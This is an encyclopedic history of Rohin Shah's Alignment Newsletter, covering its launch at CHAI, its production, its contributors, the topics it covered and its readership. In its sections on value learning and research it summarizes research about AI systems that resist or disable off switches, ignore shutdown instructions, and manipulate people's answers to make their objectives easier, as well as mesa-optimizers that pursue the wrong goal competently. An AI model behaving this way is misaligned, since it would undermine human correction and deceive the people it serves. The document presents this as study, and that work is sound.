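# The Alignment Newsletter under Rohin Shah at Berkeley, 2018 to 2020

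## How a reading list for one research group became a public newsletter

The Alignment Newsletter began as a private reading list that Rohin Shah, a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, compiled for the other members of his research group. The first public issue went out by email on 9 April 2018. In *Alignment Newsletter*, his index of the issues, Shah (2018) described it as a weekly publication with recent content relevant to AI alignment. The emails summarized new research and usually gave an opinion on it.

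### Alignment, value learning and CHAI

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Issue #1 included a summary of a post by the researcher Paul Christiano, who used the term in this narrow sense. Under his definition, an aligned system can still make mistakes, for instance by misjudging when it may interrupt someone. Christiano also wanted to prevent catastrophic mistakes, but thought that less urgent than getting the system to aim at the right thing.

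In *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, a talk from the sixth year of his PhD, Shah made a fairly modest case for working on the problem. AI systems smarter than people could become the dominant force on the planet, as humans did to the detriment of gorillas. Shah argued that people should therefore have a sound technical reason to expect powerful AI systems to be good for them, and he thought nobody yet had one, though this didn't mean that disaster was coming. His impression was that virtually everyone in the field accepted this argument, whatever else they disagreed about.

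Value learning is one family of responses. Its proponents want an AI system to infer what people want from evidence such as their behavior, instead of being given a fixed objective. A fixed objective has to be right in every situation the system meets, and no one knows how to write one that is. The idea is more modest than its name suggests, since a robot that learned how to clean your room and then did it reliably would count. Shah suggested that "specification learning" might have been a better name.

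One formal version is the assistance game, in which one human knows the objective but can't state it outright, and a machine must work out that objective and serve it. Because the machine is unsure of the objective, it has a reason to ask. If the human reaches for the off switch, the machine can infer that it was doing a poor job, and so has a reason to allow the shutdown. A machine with a fixed objective has an incentive to resist, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. Shah told his audience that these games take an extremely large amount of computation to solve. They also require a good model of how people's behavior relates to their preferences, which is itself a hard problem.

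The newsletter began at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley group that worked on questions of this sort. According to its progress report (CHAI, 2020), the center was founded in 2016 and had its headquarters at UC Berkeley, with branches at Michigan and Cornell.

Shah joined CHAI partway through his PhD, which the group's page about him, *Rohin Shah*, dates to 2014–2020. He spent the early years on program synthesis, the study of how to make computers write programs that meet a given description. He then became convinced that building safe, aligned AI was important, and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year. Those dates put the move in the autumn of 2017, about half a year before the first public issue. This fits with Shah (2021), *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, where he wrote that he had been working in AI safety for a year and a half around the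 newsletter's first anniversary. He added that everything had probably still felt confusing to him then, and that his views had seemed to change wildly every couple of months. Shah was therefore new to the subject when he started the newsletter, but a newcomer has to read widely anyway, and he was already writing summaries for his own notes.

Shah's first project at CHAI gives some idea of what he was reading for. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), he explained his reasoning at the time. He thought a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximizer, an agent that picks whichever action does best on average by some measure of value. Its behavior would then depend on that measure, and the natural way to get the measure right was to learn it from what people do. The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions.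 But existing versions assumed that people pursue their goals optimally, and they don't. For example, someone may prefer two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but when day 30 arrives, take the one chocolate instead of waiting another day for two.

Shah's idea was to learn a person's biases and goals together, using a neural network to model the person's planning. Filan objected that behavior alone can't reveal the goal, because someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. Shah agreed, and said that in his experiments a system acting on the goals learned by the naive version achieved roughly nothing. He had to add an assumption, either that the goals are already known for some of the tasks or that people are at least close to optimal. In early 2018 he still held the view that had motivated this work, but by the time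 of the interview he no longer agreed with it.

### A scattered literature

People following alignment research in 2018 had to check several places. Academic papers appeared on the preprint server arXiv, and much of the rest appeared on personal blogs and discussion forums. The Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, opened only during the newsletter's first year.

In April 2018, a reader following alignment research on the forum LessWrong had to pick it out from posts on unrelated subjects. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the site, preserves the list of posts from the first ten days of that month. In one, Wei Dai asks whether an AI system can safely learn corrigibility, meaning roughly a disposition to accept human correction. Another is a collection of cases in which AI systems satisfied their objective as written but not as intended, and a third is a technical result about logical inductors,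 a mathematical model of reasoning. The same list includes posts about a Passover seder in New York, a role-playing game based on Harry Potter fan fiction and the decline of insects, as well as a series about one person's diet. Several entries are only links to other sites, including OpenAI's blog and personal websites.

The forum wasn't always the first place to find a post. Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* is dated 10 April on the GreaterWrong list, a day after Shah summarized it in issue #1, so he had presumably found it elsewhere. It is also hard to think of a search that would have turned up all three pieces he put at the top of that issue: OpenAI's charter, Matthew Rahtz's account of trying to reproduce a deep reinforcement learning paper, and a primer on voting theory.

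### From a seminar to five emails

The newsletter began with a suggestion at a CHAI seminar that the members take turns finding new papers and sending them around. Shah already had a system for finding papers for himself, so he offered to do the whole job alone. He thought he could save his colleagues more time if he didn't just list the papers but also summarized each one briefly and said when it was worth reading. Most of them could then skip most of the papers.

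Shah wrote these emails inside CHAI for a little under two months, which puts the first in February 2018. He called them weekly when he announced the public version, but there were only five, covering about two months of material, so they must have been less frequent at first.

Shah changed the format during the trial. By the fourth email he had realized that he couldn't summarize everything he found, and from then on he sent some links without summaries. He also sorted the material into more categories. The first public issue shows both changes. Its section on "agent foundations", the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason, has three links and no summaries. The interpretability section has a long paragraph on a single paper about program synthesis, Shah's old subject, where he admitted he was biased in its favor.

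The emails quickly proved useful, and Shah soon considered making them public, since more readers would mean more time saved. He held back because the project still seemed unsettled. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) accurately describes the newsletter as "incubated at CHAI during 2018", although the private stage had ended by early April.

### The launch and the six-month commitment

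On 9 April 2018, Shah emailed Issue #1 to himself and one test recipient. He posted it on LessWrong the same day, explaining that he had been writing such emails for CHAI and that they had been useful enough to share. The second issue, a week later, had 141 subscribers. Later, when people seemed to find the newsletter useful, he added public versions of the five internal emails to the archive.

At this stage, Shah wanted only to give technical safety researchers a list of the week's relevant reading and help them decide what to open. He had more in place than this required, including a database of his reading and a script that turned it into an email.

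Shah tested the newsletter privately first because he thought people have a limited willingness to try new things, and everyone who launches a project draws on the same supply. If two to five alignment newsletters had already started and fizzled out before his, readers would have expected another to fail and wouldn't have bothered to subscribe. A poor launch therefore also makes it harder for later projects to attract people. Shah wanted to be fairly confident that he had a good product before he launched it publicly, and testing it at CHAI let him make his early mistakes without reducing the public's willingness to try new projects.

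He compared this with the usual advice to startups, which is to release early and improve quickly. He was not sure how far he disagreed, since a trial inside CHAI may well count as an early release. But a startup faces fierce competition and has no reason to care whether it uses up the public's patience, while Shah thought that someone starting a project for a small research community does, and should therefore plan more in advance.

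For the same reason, Shah committed to himself before the launch that he would keep writing for at least six months, as long as most other people thought the newsletter was valuable. He didn't want it to fail because he had lost interest, which would have used up readers' patience without showing whether the idea could work. If it failed because nobody wanted to read a newsletter about AI alignment, that would be good for the community to know. Shah also thought that projects suffer when their quality varies with one person's motivation. After a year, he replaced the six-month commitment with a rolling three-month one. If he ever decided to stop, he would continue for three more months while he worked out what should happen to the newsletter.

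The commitment probably had little observable effect. It was private, so it can't have reassured a hesitant subscriber, and Shah said he could not point to any good outcome from it. He did keep it. His index has thirteen issues at exact weekly intervals from 9 April to 2 July 2018, and it reaches issue #52 before the first anniversary. But someone who was already reading the papers might have done the same without a promise. Shah gave most of these reasons a year after the launch, and he warned that he was surely rationalizing some of them. There is stronger evidence for the private trial, because the five emails exist.

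Shah's one clear regret about his preparation was that he had not first studied other newsletters, such as *Import AI*, Jack Clark's weekly newsletter on AI research and policy. He evidently knew it well, since issue #1 of his own newsletter referred readers to it for three items on AI strategy and policy, but he had not asked why it worked. If he had, he thought, he might have seen from the start that opinions and fuller summaries were worth the effort. Instead he moved toward them gradually over a couple of months.

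### Shah's move to DeepMind

Shah wrote the newsletter until 2020 as a student at Berkeley, where Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell were his advisors. His dissertation on value learning, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argued that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a robot can learn something about what they want by looking around. The method is especially good at inferring what the robot should leave alone, which people forget to mention. A robot that acted only on these inferences would mostly try to keep everything as it found it, so Shah combined the method with other evidence about people's preferences.

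Shah had left CHAI for DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, by the middle of December 2020, though the exact date is unclear. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021), a news item of 1 January 2021, reported that he was now a research scientist on DeepMind's technical AGI safety team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) An issue of the newsletter that advertised a training program with a 15 December application deadline already had a note saying that Shah worked at DeepMind and that the views in it were his own. Filan, in the episode published on 11 December, still introduced him as a Berkeley student who would soon be joining DeepMind, most likely because they had recorded the conversation some time before. Shah continued the newsletter after the move, and his index runs to issue #173.

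## How each issue was produced: sources, database, summarizers and audio

In the newsletter's first year, Shah found papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter, and Arxiv Sanity, a website that helps people sort through new arXiv papers. He entered them in a spreadsheet, where he or another summarizer wrote the summaries. A script then turned the new material into an email, which went out through the mailing service Mailchimp. Shah also posted the issues on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and Twitter.

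By April 2019, Twitter was showing Shah more controversial and attention-grabbing posts and less academic work, even though he tried not to click on such posts. Arxiv Sanity, his main source of academic papers, had more or less stopped working for him, and he didn't know why. He asked readers for alternatives and said that if he found none, he might summarize whatever academic papers interested him, recent or not. Forum posts were easier to find, and the new Alignment Forum soon had more than he could cover.

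### What an entry contained

A full entry has a title, the authors' names, a summary and an opinion. Issue #66, from the autumn of 2019, opens with a typical one, in which a summarizer who signed as Matthew covers Vladimir Mikulik's post "2-D Robustness".

Robustness is how well a system performs in situations unlike those in its training. Researchers usually treat it as a single quantity, but Mikulik separates the robustness of a system's capabilities from the robustness of its alignment. The distinction matters most for mesa optimization, in which training produces a system that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that may differ from the one used to train it. The outcome that most worries Mikulik is that such a system keeps its capabilities in a new environment but not its alignment, and so competently pursues the wrong objective.

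Matthew then gave his opinion that the distinction explained why a failure of robustness could end in catastrophe, when one might expect the system just to stop working well. Shah added his own opinion, strongly agreeing and saying he preferred to think only about systems whose capabilities are robust but whose goals are not. He thought the question of whether such a system is carrying out a search internally was much messier. The entry is a little over 200 words long.

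Many entries had fewer parts. In the same issue, a summary of a paper on measuring how similar two images look has no opinion, and a post by Issa Rice comparing several approaches to alignment is listed only by title and author. Entries also relied on earlier ones. Matthew could use the term "mesa optimization" without much explanation because his summary linked to issue #58, which had introduced it.

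Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature. Researchers write about ideas they believe are important, so even an honest paper tends to be too positive about its subject, and many papers are written partly to impress. Someone who didn't do the work can give readers a better sense of how much it matters. Shah recognized that his summaries of his own posts lacked this outside view, but he had no easy solution.

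The summaries changed more than the opinions did. Shah started with what he later called advertisements and moved toward explanations. An advertisement gives the problem and the results, so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. An explanation also gives the main ideas behind the results, defines the jargon and offers examples, so that many readers won't need the paper. He aimed to make the longer summaries more useful than a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion together. A few issues covered a single subject, such as #127, on a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its environment.

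### The database and the script

Shah kept notes on his reading in a Google Doc, which he replaced with a private spreadsheet before the launch. He later made a public version of the spreadsheet, the database, which holds everything the newsletter has sent and a few other papers.

Like the database, the emails group papers by category. A Mandarin translation of an issue from early 2019 shows the layout used at the time. Highlights come first, followed by technical alignment work under headings such as interpretability and robustness, then AI strategy and policy, other progress in AI, and news. Apart from the news, the issue has seven summaries and ten links without summaries. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, the first two people to join Shah, each wrote two of the summaries, and the other three are unsigned.

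Those three were Shah's. When Ngo joined, Shah added a "Summarizer" column to the spreadsheet and changed a few lines of code. A blank meant that Shah had written the summary himself. The script stopped with an error if the column contained anything other than a blank, "Richard" or "Dan H". It also stopped if an entry had an opinion but no summary. It must have allowed summaries without opinions, since plenty of entries have them. By issue #66 Shah was signing his own summaries like everyone else.

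For months, Shah copied in links to entries in earlier issues by hand. Then he added a tag that he could type into a summary or opinion, and the script found the entry and inserted the link.

The script also produced two versions of each issue, because CHAI's members continued to get a private edition after the public launch. Shah put his strong criticisms in the private edition, and the script removed them from the public one. He kept them private partly because he expected many of them to rest on misunderstandings. A ready-made newsletter tool might not have allowed this, or the "Summarizer" column. Shah thought the main benefit of writing his own system was that he could adapt it to needs he had not foreseen.

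Shah came to see the database as the main product. A year after the launch, he told readers to think of him as someone who kept a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and happened to send out a weekly "changelog". A person starting a literature review could go to the relevant categories and use the summaries to choose what to read. Someone who came across a new paper could search for its title and read the summary and opinion before deciding whether to read the paper. The database also helped readers trace ideas that had appeared only in blog posts, which Google Scholar covers badly. He recommended Google Scholar for academic ideas.

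Shah used the database a couple of times a week, often to remind himself what he had thought of a paper he had read long before. He expected it to be more useful to him than to other people, because the categories made intuitive sense to him and he read far more than most researchers. As a guide to the field, it had large gaps. It had no material from before 2018, and he often left out good work in agent foundations because he found it hard to understand.

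Shah still recommended the database in 2021. He suggested that busy readers could skip the weekly email and look up papers as they needed them, or read only the highlights. That August he pointed readers to AI Safety Papers, an app by Ozzie Gooen, as a possibly better way to search the same summaries.

### From weekly to fortnightly and back

Shah kept the newsletter on its weekly schedule for most of its first year but fell more than a week behind in the last month or two. He didn't consider this a mistake, because the newsletter was an important goal for him but not an obligation, and he was willing to publish an issue late if he ran out of time.

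On 21 August 2019, Shah told readers in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* that the newsletter had slowed to one issue every other week. He had a backlog of over 100 articles that he would probably have liked to send out. People were publishing more, and he was spending less time on the newsletter because his other work seemed more promising and he was learning less from reading papers than he had at the start.

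In April 2021, at the newsletter's third anniversary, Shah noticed that he had only reached #145, when a weekly newsletter should have been at #157. He remembered skipping a couple of weeks, but not twelve. He then worked out that he had forgotten the summer of 2019, when the newsletter was fortnightly.

Judging by the issue numbers, the slowdown probably began earlier, in the spring. Issue #62 mentioned the call for contributors, so it can't have come out before 21 August, when an unbroken weekly run would have reached #72. Shah was still roughly on schedule in early April, so he had fallen about ten issues behind in four and a half months, during which he averaged one issue a fortnight. That accounts for all but about two of the twelve missing issues.

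Shah returned to a weekly schedule once he had new contributors. The last issue of 2020 was almost certainly #131, because he posted *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate* (2021) on 6 January. Issue #145 followed exactly thirteen weeks later. Issue #173 came out in July 2022, after a break of more than five months that year, and was still the latest in Shah's index in November 2025.

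### The summarizers

Shah wrote the newsletter alone until September 2018, when Ngo volunteered to summarize papers on various topics. Hendrycks joined soon afterwards and focused on robustness and on uncertainty, meaning how well systems can detect when they might be wrong. Their help didn't reduce Shah's hours much, because the summaries were also getting longer.

In April 2019 Shah considered expanding the team by paying people, writing better guides for new summarizers, or letting anyone send in summaries while he wrote the opinions. He decided against it because a larger team would take more coordination and he worried about keeping up the quality. It seemed better to him to summarize a smaller share of the literature and add the remaining papers to the database as links.

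By August Shah had changed his mind, partly because of the backlog and partly because he had developed his own views about alignment as he learned more. He thought these views had made him worse at reading other people's posts from their point of view. He expected that, unless he put in a lot of effort, he would do worse than he would have a year or so earlier on an Ideological Turing Test, in which you try to present a position so well that its supporters take you for one of them. He hoped that more writers would bring a wider range of opinions to the newsletter.

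The call was for people likely to write at least 20 summaries over time, including at least four in the first month while they learned the job. Someone with deep expertise in a subject the newsletter rarely covered, such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should), could instead expect to summarize the relevant papers for six months. Applicants needed only basic familiarity with the arguments about AI safety, but somewhat more knowledge of the topic they wanted to write about.

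To apply, each candidate wrote a summary and an opinion on one of six articles Shah had listed or on another the newsletter hadn't yet summarized. He expected this to take one to four hours, and he might publish the result with the writer's permission. Shah couldn't promise to pay anyone. He thought he could probably get a grant, but he hadn't looked into it, and the paperwork might take up the time the summarizers saved him. He described the arrangement as an experiment with about an 80% chance of becoming long-term.

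Shah also wanted a publisher, who would assemble the finished entries into an issue, send it out for proofreading, correct the typos and update the database. These tasks took him about half an hour per issue. A publisher with one to three hours a week could also improve the design and test which versions readers engaged with, which Shah had not found time to do. So many people expressed interest that he soon updated the post to say he had enough candidates.

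CHAI reported that by 28 September 2019 Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher and the newsletter had eight active summarizers. CHAI introduced them as a paid team, but in its list of changes it said only that everyone helping could choose to be paid.

The new writers first appeared in issue #66, under the names Matthew, Asya, Flo, Nicholas and Zach. Shah wrote three of the issue's ten summaries, including one of a fellowship announcement. He still edited every summary and opinion. He took on six people after the call, making eight with Ngo and Hendrycks, which matches CHAI's figure. He later counted nine contributors besides himself, so one more person must have joined at some other time.

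By April 2021, more than half of the team of nine had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote them only occasionally, so Shah was again writing most of the newsletter. Arndt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, still helped to publish it, along with Sawyer Bernath of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research groups.

Shah still considered the experiment a success. The new summarizers were easier to train than he expected, and most wrote a fair number of good summaries before they stopped contributing. The newsletter also returned to a weekly schedule while taking less of his time. Continuing this way would have meant recruiting new people every so often. He chose not to because he now covered fewer papers and wanted the newsletter to be about his own views.

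This is a reasonable account of the workload, but it fits less well with the call's other purpose, which was to offset Shah's growing attachment to his own perspective. The contributors did bring in other opinions for a while. When they left, he accepted a newsletter with a narrower range of opinions, though he had hired them partly to prevent that.

### Design, translation and audio

For its first two years the newsletter was long and plain. In April 2019 Shah called it a giant "wall of text" and doubted that it was fun to read. He had tried categories and shorter paragraphs, but thought it needed something much more drastic. He asked for a volunteer to improve its appearance, as long as the new design added no more than about half an hour to his work each week. The redesign came in March 2020, and he thought it had largely solved the problem.

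By April 2019 the newsletter was also available in Mandarin. Xiaohu Zhu had offered to translate it, and Shah copied the translations onto the newsletter's web page, hoping to reach AI researchers in China. The surviving translation from early 2019 is complete, including the application deadlines, but it has errors typical of machine translation. The heading for "exploration", which in AI means trying out unfamiliar actions, uses a Chinese word for prospecting for minerals. The title of a post about general intelligence uses the Chinese word for intelligence gathered by spies. Researchers who already knew the English terms could probably have guessed the meaning, but other readers would have been confused.

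Robert Miles recorded the audio version, the Alignment Newsletter Podcast. Clearer Thinking, an interview podcast that had him as a guest, introduced him as a science communicator with a YouTube channel about AI safety. Miles's episodes follow the written issues, including the opinions and job advertisements. The emails linked to the recording with a warning that it might not be up yet, so subscribers could generally read an issue before hearing it.

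It is unclear when the recordings began, but the podcast must have existed by the autumn of 2019, because #66 had a link to an audio version. It may be older, since a reader who commented on Shah's review of the first year mentioned listening to issues as well as reading them. But the comment could have been written long after the review, and the reader may have been using text-to-speech software. An online catalogue, *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is a poor guide to the starting date. It has 100 episodes, the latest of them #173, so counting back one issue at a time would put the first at #74, which is too late. It also skips from #172 to #163, although Miles recorded at least one of the issues in between.

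## What the newsletter covered and how much of it was value learning

The newsletter covered much more than value learning. Issue #105, from the middle of 2020, opens with David Roodman's study of economic growth since 10,000 BCE. Roodman found that world output had doubled faster and faster, and that the trend, if it continued, would reach infinity around 2047. Shah thought this made explosive growth plausible, though growth would hit some limit. The second highlight is Alex Flint's definition of optimizing systems as those that tend to reach a small set of end states from many starting points, even when disturbed on the way. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but doesn't qualify, because it can't fill an empty bottle.

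The rest of the issue has headings such as "agent foundations", "learning human intent", "preventing bad behavior", "forecasting" and "AI strategy and policy". Issue #94, from that spring, also has a section on groups of agents and, under "other progress in AI", a paper on robots that learn to move by imitating animals. Shah covered general AI research because he thought alignment researchers needed a good understanding of how AI was developing.

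"Learning human intent" was the heading closest to value learning, and three of the nine entries in #94 are under it. All three are about learning from demonstrations, and two concern a competition to obtain a diamond in Minecraft using recordings of human players. An AI system can learn to find diamonds this way without learning much about what people want, so the heading was broader than value learning.

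### Shah's own research

Shah was doing value-learning research while he wrote the newsletter. CHAI's *Rohin Publishes “Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously”* (2019) reported that he had posted a summary of his paper on human biases to the Alignment Forum. In late 2018 he had also published a series of posts there called the Value Learning sequence. Despite its name, the sequence came largely from his growing doubts about his original view, that the task was to find the right measure of value for an AI system to maximize. By then he thought LessWrong was far too attached to that idea.

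"Learning Preferences by Looking at the World", a post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, explains the idea behind Shah's dissertation. The post is based on the paper "Preferences Implicit in the State of the World", which they wrote with Jordan Alexander, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, according to the notes to an episode of TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning.

Suppose you tell a household robot to cross a room, and a vase is on the shortest route. The robot's reward function, which gives the score it tries to maximize, depends only on reaching the other side, so breaking the vase doesn't lower the score.

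The robot can still learn from the fact that the vase is intact. People have been using the room for some time. For each set of preferences they might have, the robot works out how they would probably have behaved and how likely the room would then be to look as it does now. If they didn't care about the vase, they would have taken the shortest route, and one of them would probably have knocked it over. If they did care, they would have walked around it. The intact vase is therefore evidence that they care, and this is an application of Bayes' rule:

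P(preferences | room) ∝ P(room | preferences) × P(preferences)

The first term on the right adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have left the room in its present state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vase would have survived 90% of the time if people cared about it and 10% of the time if they didn't. A robot that initially thought both equally likely would become 90% confident that people care. It would combine this with its instructions and go around the vase. It would learn much less from a vase on a high shelf, which would probably have survived whether or not people cared about it.

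The original algorithm worked only in small environments. It had to be given a model of how the environment behaved and a list of features that might matter, and it accounted for every possible past. Shah and his colleagues later developed a version that learned the features and simulated only likely pasts. Given a single snapshot of a simulated animal balancing on one leg, it learned to imitate the balancing, though not very precisely.

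Years later, a LessWrong commenter took the post as typical of alignment writing before 2020. They argued that if someone built a robot that cleaned a room well without breaking vases, alignment researchers should admit that a substantial part of the problem, as they had described it, was solved. Shah replied that people shouldn't read too much into papers written for machine learning conferences, because reviewers could object to any mention of AGI as a motive. He had probably worried until about mid-2019 that leaving out a small part of what people value could be disastrous. But he had continued some of these projects partly because he liked to finish things and partly because he needed a thesis, so his research is an imperfect guide to what he thought was important at the time.

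### A count of the headline subjects

The issue titles give a rough measure of how much the newsletter emphasized value learning. In Shah's index, issues have descriptive titles from #54 onward, and 78 of these appeared by the end of 2020. The table assigns each one to a single subject based only on its title, using the first subject if the title has two. An issue counts as value learning if its title is about inferring preferences or a reward function from evidence. Issue #69 also counts, because the book in its title proposes that approach.

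| Headline subject | Issues | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews, research agendas and frameworks | #72, #74, #84, #85, #94, #95, #96, #103, #115, #118, #119, #120, #130 | 13 |
| General AI research | #56, #60, #65, #75, #77, #82, #83, #92, #102, #113, #129 | 11 |
| Value learning | #64, #69, #70, #89, #100, #106, #110, #123 | 8 |
| Robustness, testing and safety engineering | #57, #62, #66, #73, #76, #109, #112, #117 | 8 |
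| Forecasting and routes to AGI | #63, #87, #97, #99, #101, #105, #121, #125 | 8 |
| Preventing harmful behavior | #54, #68, #71, #91, #114, #124, #126 | 7 |
| Arguments about AI risk | #59, #80, #88, #93, #108, #122 | 6 |
| Theory of agents and optimization | #78, #90, #107, #127, #131 | 5 |
| Overseeing capable AI systems | #79, #81, #86, #104 | 4 |
| Interpretability | #98, #111, #116 | 3 |
| Governance | #55, #61, #128 | 3 |
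| Inner alignment | #58, #67 | 2 |

Inner alignment is the problem of making sure a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on. In his talk, Shah imagined a program that learns to win at tic-tac-toe by looking for three in a row. If you then give it Connect Four, where you need four in a row, it may keep looking for three and lose. Oversight is hard when an AI system's work takes a lot of effort to check. Shah's example was a system that writes a novel by copying passages from five books in a library, so its supervisor would have to search the whole library to catch the copying.

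Value learning accounts for eight of the 78 headlines, or about 10%, the same as robustness and forecasting, and more than governance and inner alignment combined. A broader definition could raise the count to 14, or 18%, by including the issues on learning skills from human play (#65), recursive reward modeling (#79), the values AI should have (#85), alignment as translation (#94), generalizing as humans would (#109) and the ethical intuitions of language models (#113).

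But the titles probably understate how much value learning the newsletter contained, because they show only the lead item. Shah chose highlights by asking whether most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading them. When he described his editorial policy in #149, in 2021, his example of a paper that would fail this test was a collection of practical tips for learning from human feedback, which might be very useful, but mostly to people who worked with such systems. Ordinary progress in value learning would therefore tend to appear lower in an issue and not in its title.

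The count also leaves out the first 53 issues, whose titles give only a number and sometimes a date. In #149, Shah recalled that at first only a few subfields, especially reward learning, had seemed relevant to him, and that he had tried to cover most of the good work in them. So the emphasis on value learning was probably strongest in those early issues.

### What Shah argued about value learning

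Shah often criticized value learning when he covered it. Issue #69, which he reposted as *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, is a special issue on a book by one of his advisors. Russell proposed replacing fixed objectives with the principles behind the assistance game. Shah agreed with this change of aim but used his opinion mainly to explain where he disagreed.

Russell expected powerful AI to require several conceptual breakthroughs, such as in understanding language and building on earlier knowledge. Shah thought that learning alone might be enough. Their disagreement affected which safety problems mattered, because inner alignment is a problem for systems that get their goals through training. Shah also thought Russell's book gave the impression that, with one person and one robot, the right objective would be enough for safety. An uncertain robot might let people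 correct its mistakes about their preferences, but it wasn't obvious to him that this would be good enough.

The same issue covers "The Off-Switch Game", a paper that gives a mathematical version of the argument about off switches. In the game, a robot can take an action worth *u* to a person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or wait and let the person decide. A perfectly rational person allows the action if *u* is positive and switches the robot off if it is negative, so waiting is worth max(*u*, 0). Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. Acting at once is worth 0 on average, while waiting is worth 5. But if the person sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is confident that the action is good, it may do better to go ahead without asking. A very uncertain robot will defer more but be less useful.

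Shah objected that the game ends after one decision. If it continued, a robot might prefer to disable the switch, do something it knew was harmless, and watch the person until it understood what they wanted. He didn't think this would necessarily be a disaster, and worried more about a robot that became confident in the wrong objective.

Ryan Carey and Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised related objections. Carey showed that a robot with mistaken beliefs about the objective may ignore an instruction to shut down, though an off switch is supposed to work when everything else has failed. Yudkowsky pointed out that a robot will eventually learn all it can and then behave as if it had a fixed objective. Shah replied that this is dangerous only if what it has learned is wrong. Russell answered that the robot should never rule out any hypothesis completely. Shah thought this could work in principle, but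 that it might take too much computation and didn't clearly allow for changes in people's preferences.

The lead paper in #100, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), is about a different danger. It showed that a system that learns its objective while acting on it may try to influence what it learns. Shah explained in his summary that a badly designed system may have an incentive to update in a particular direction because this will make its objective easier to achieve later. For example, a robot that asks which room you want cleaned could phrase the question so that you choose the easier one. A learning process is "unriggable" if the system can't push it toward an easier objective in this way. It is "uninfluenceable" if the system learns the objective by discovering facts about the world that its own actions don't change. Every uninfluenceable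 process is also unriggable.

### Optimism about risk and GPT-3

Issue #80 covers interviews by the research group AI Impacts with four people who were fairly optimistic about AI, including Shah. In *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, Shah put the chance that AI would not cause an existential catastrophe at around 90%, even without extra work by longtermists (people who give priority to the long-term future). He expected problems to appear gradually and AI researchers to fix them, because nobody wants to build a system that works against them. Other people expected superficial fixes that would fail in more capable systems, and Shah didn't know why their intuitions differed from his.

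His estimate depended heavily on AI improving gradually. If AI improved in a sudden jump, he put the chance of disaster at 70%, though he was much less sure of this number. About five months after his interview, he thought he should have put more emphasis on the points that researchers would get warnings they wouldn't ignore and that the arguments for AI risk were not conclusive.

Shah disagreed with some points in the other interviews. Paul Christiano thought that precisely stated problems about algorithms usually turn out to be solvable within ten years or provably impossible. Shah replied that this did not apply to alignment, which nobody could state without vague ideas like "trying". The economist Robin Hanson thought that a hundred or so people working on AI risk would be enough for the time being. Shah noticed that Hanson's case was more or less an argument against his own career, but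 he agreed with almost all of it.

Issue #102 led with GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, which could pick up a task from a few examples without further training. In #105, Shah used GPT-3 as evidence that training on more varied and complex tasks could bring AI systems closer to general reasoning. He didn't think GPT-3 had reached that point, and he thought limits on computing power might still keep AI from reaching it, but he considered it implausible that the chance of AGI within 20 years was below 5%. In #69, he had already disagreed with Russell, doubting that powerful AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs.

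### From overview to selection

Coverage of agent foundations remained weak, though Shah did not ignore the subject. In #94, a post by Jessica Taylor on logical counterfactuals (what would follow if a logical fact were different) appears only as a link. In #105, however, he praised Flint's definition of optimization as significantly better than earlier attempts. When a reader asked for a yearly roundup, Shah suggested taking the most interesting papers from someone else's annual literature review and looking up his summaries. He said one advantage was that the list might include agent foundations papers he had missed.

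Shah summarized fewer articles after mid-2019. His views on alignment were settling, and he acknowledged that he chose articles partly for how well they agreed with his own understanding. He thought other researchers would have made quite different choices, especially among academic papers.

By 2021, according to the policy in #149, an article had to contain a new idea, some decent evidence for it, and a plausible way for it to help an alignment researcher to be included. Shah still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post directly about alignment. For the much larger amount of work that was only relevant to alignment, he quickly judged how exciting a paper seemed, and he left out many good ones.

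Shah's views also affected the summaries. He wanted authors to agree with what he wrote, and he often let them comment before publication. But he usually left out claims he thought were wrong unless they were central to the article, in which case he normally explained his disagreement in the opinion.

Shah warned readers not to use the newsletter to judge the quality of people's work. He said he was often wrong about how important a paper was, even by his own standards. When he felt lukewarm about a paper and then talked to its authors, he almost always came away with a higher opinion of it.

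## Who read it, what it was worth and what harm it could do

Shah wrote the newsletter for technical safety researchers, but most of its subscribers probably weren't. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he reported 889 subscribers, far more than the number of people working in the field. The list usually grew by 0 to 25 people a week. Shah could explain all but one of the seven larger increases.

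| Issues | Subscribers | Shah's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| #1 to #2 | 2 to 141 | The announcement |
| #3 to #4 | 148 to 238 | Probably still the announcement |
| #14 to #15 | 328 to 405 | None that he could remember |
| #16 to #17 | 412 to 524 | A tweet by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about his favorite newsletters |
| #17 to #18 | 524 to 553 | A post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and LessWrong's promotion of issue #13 |
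| #18 to #19 | 553 to 590 | Lingering effects of the previous two weeks |
| #30 to #31 | 653 to 689 | A blog post by Rosie Campbell |

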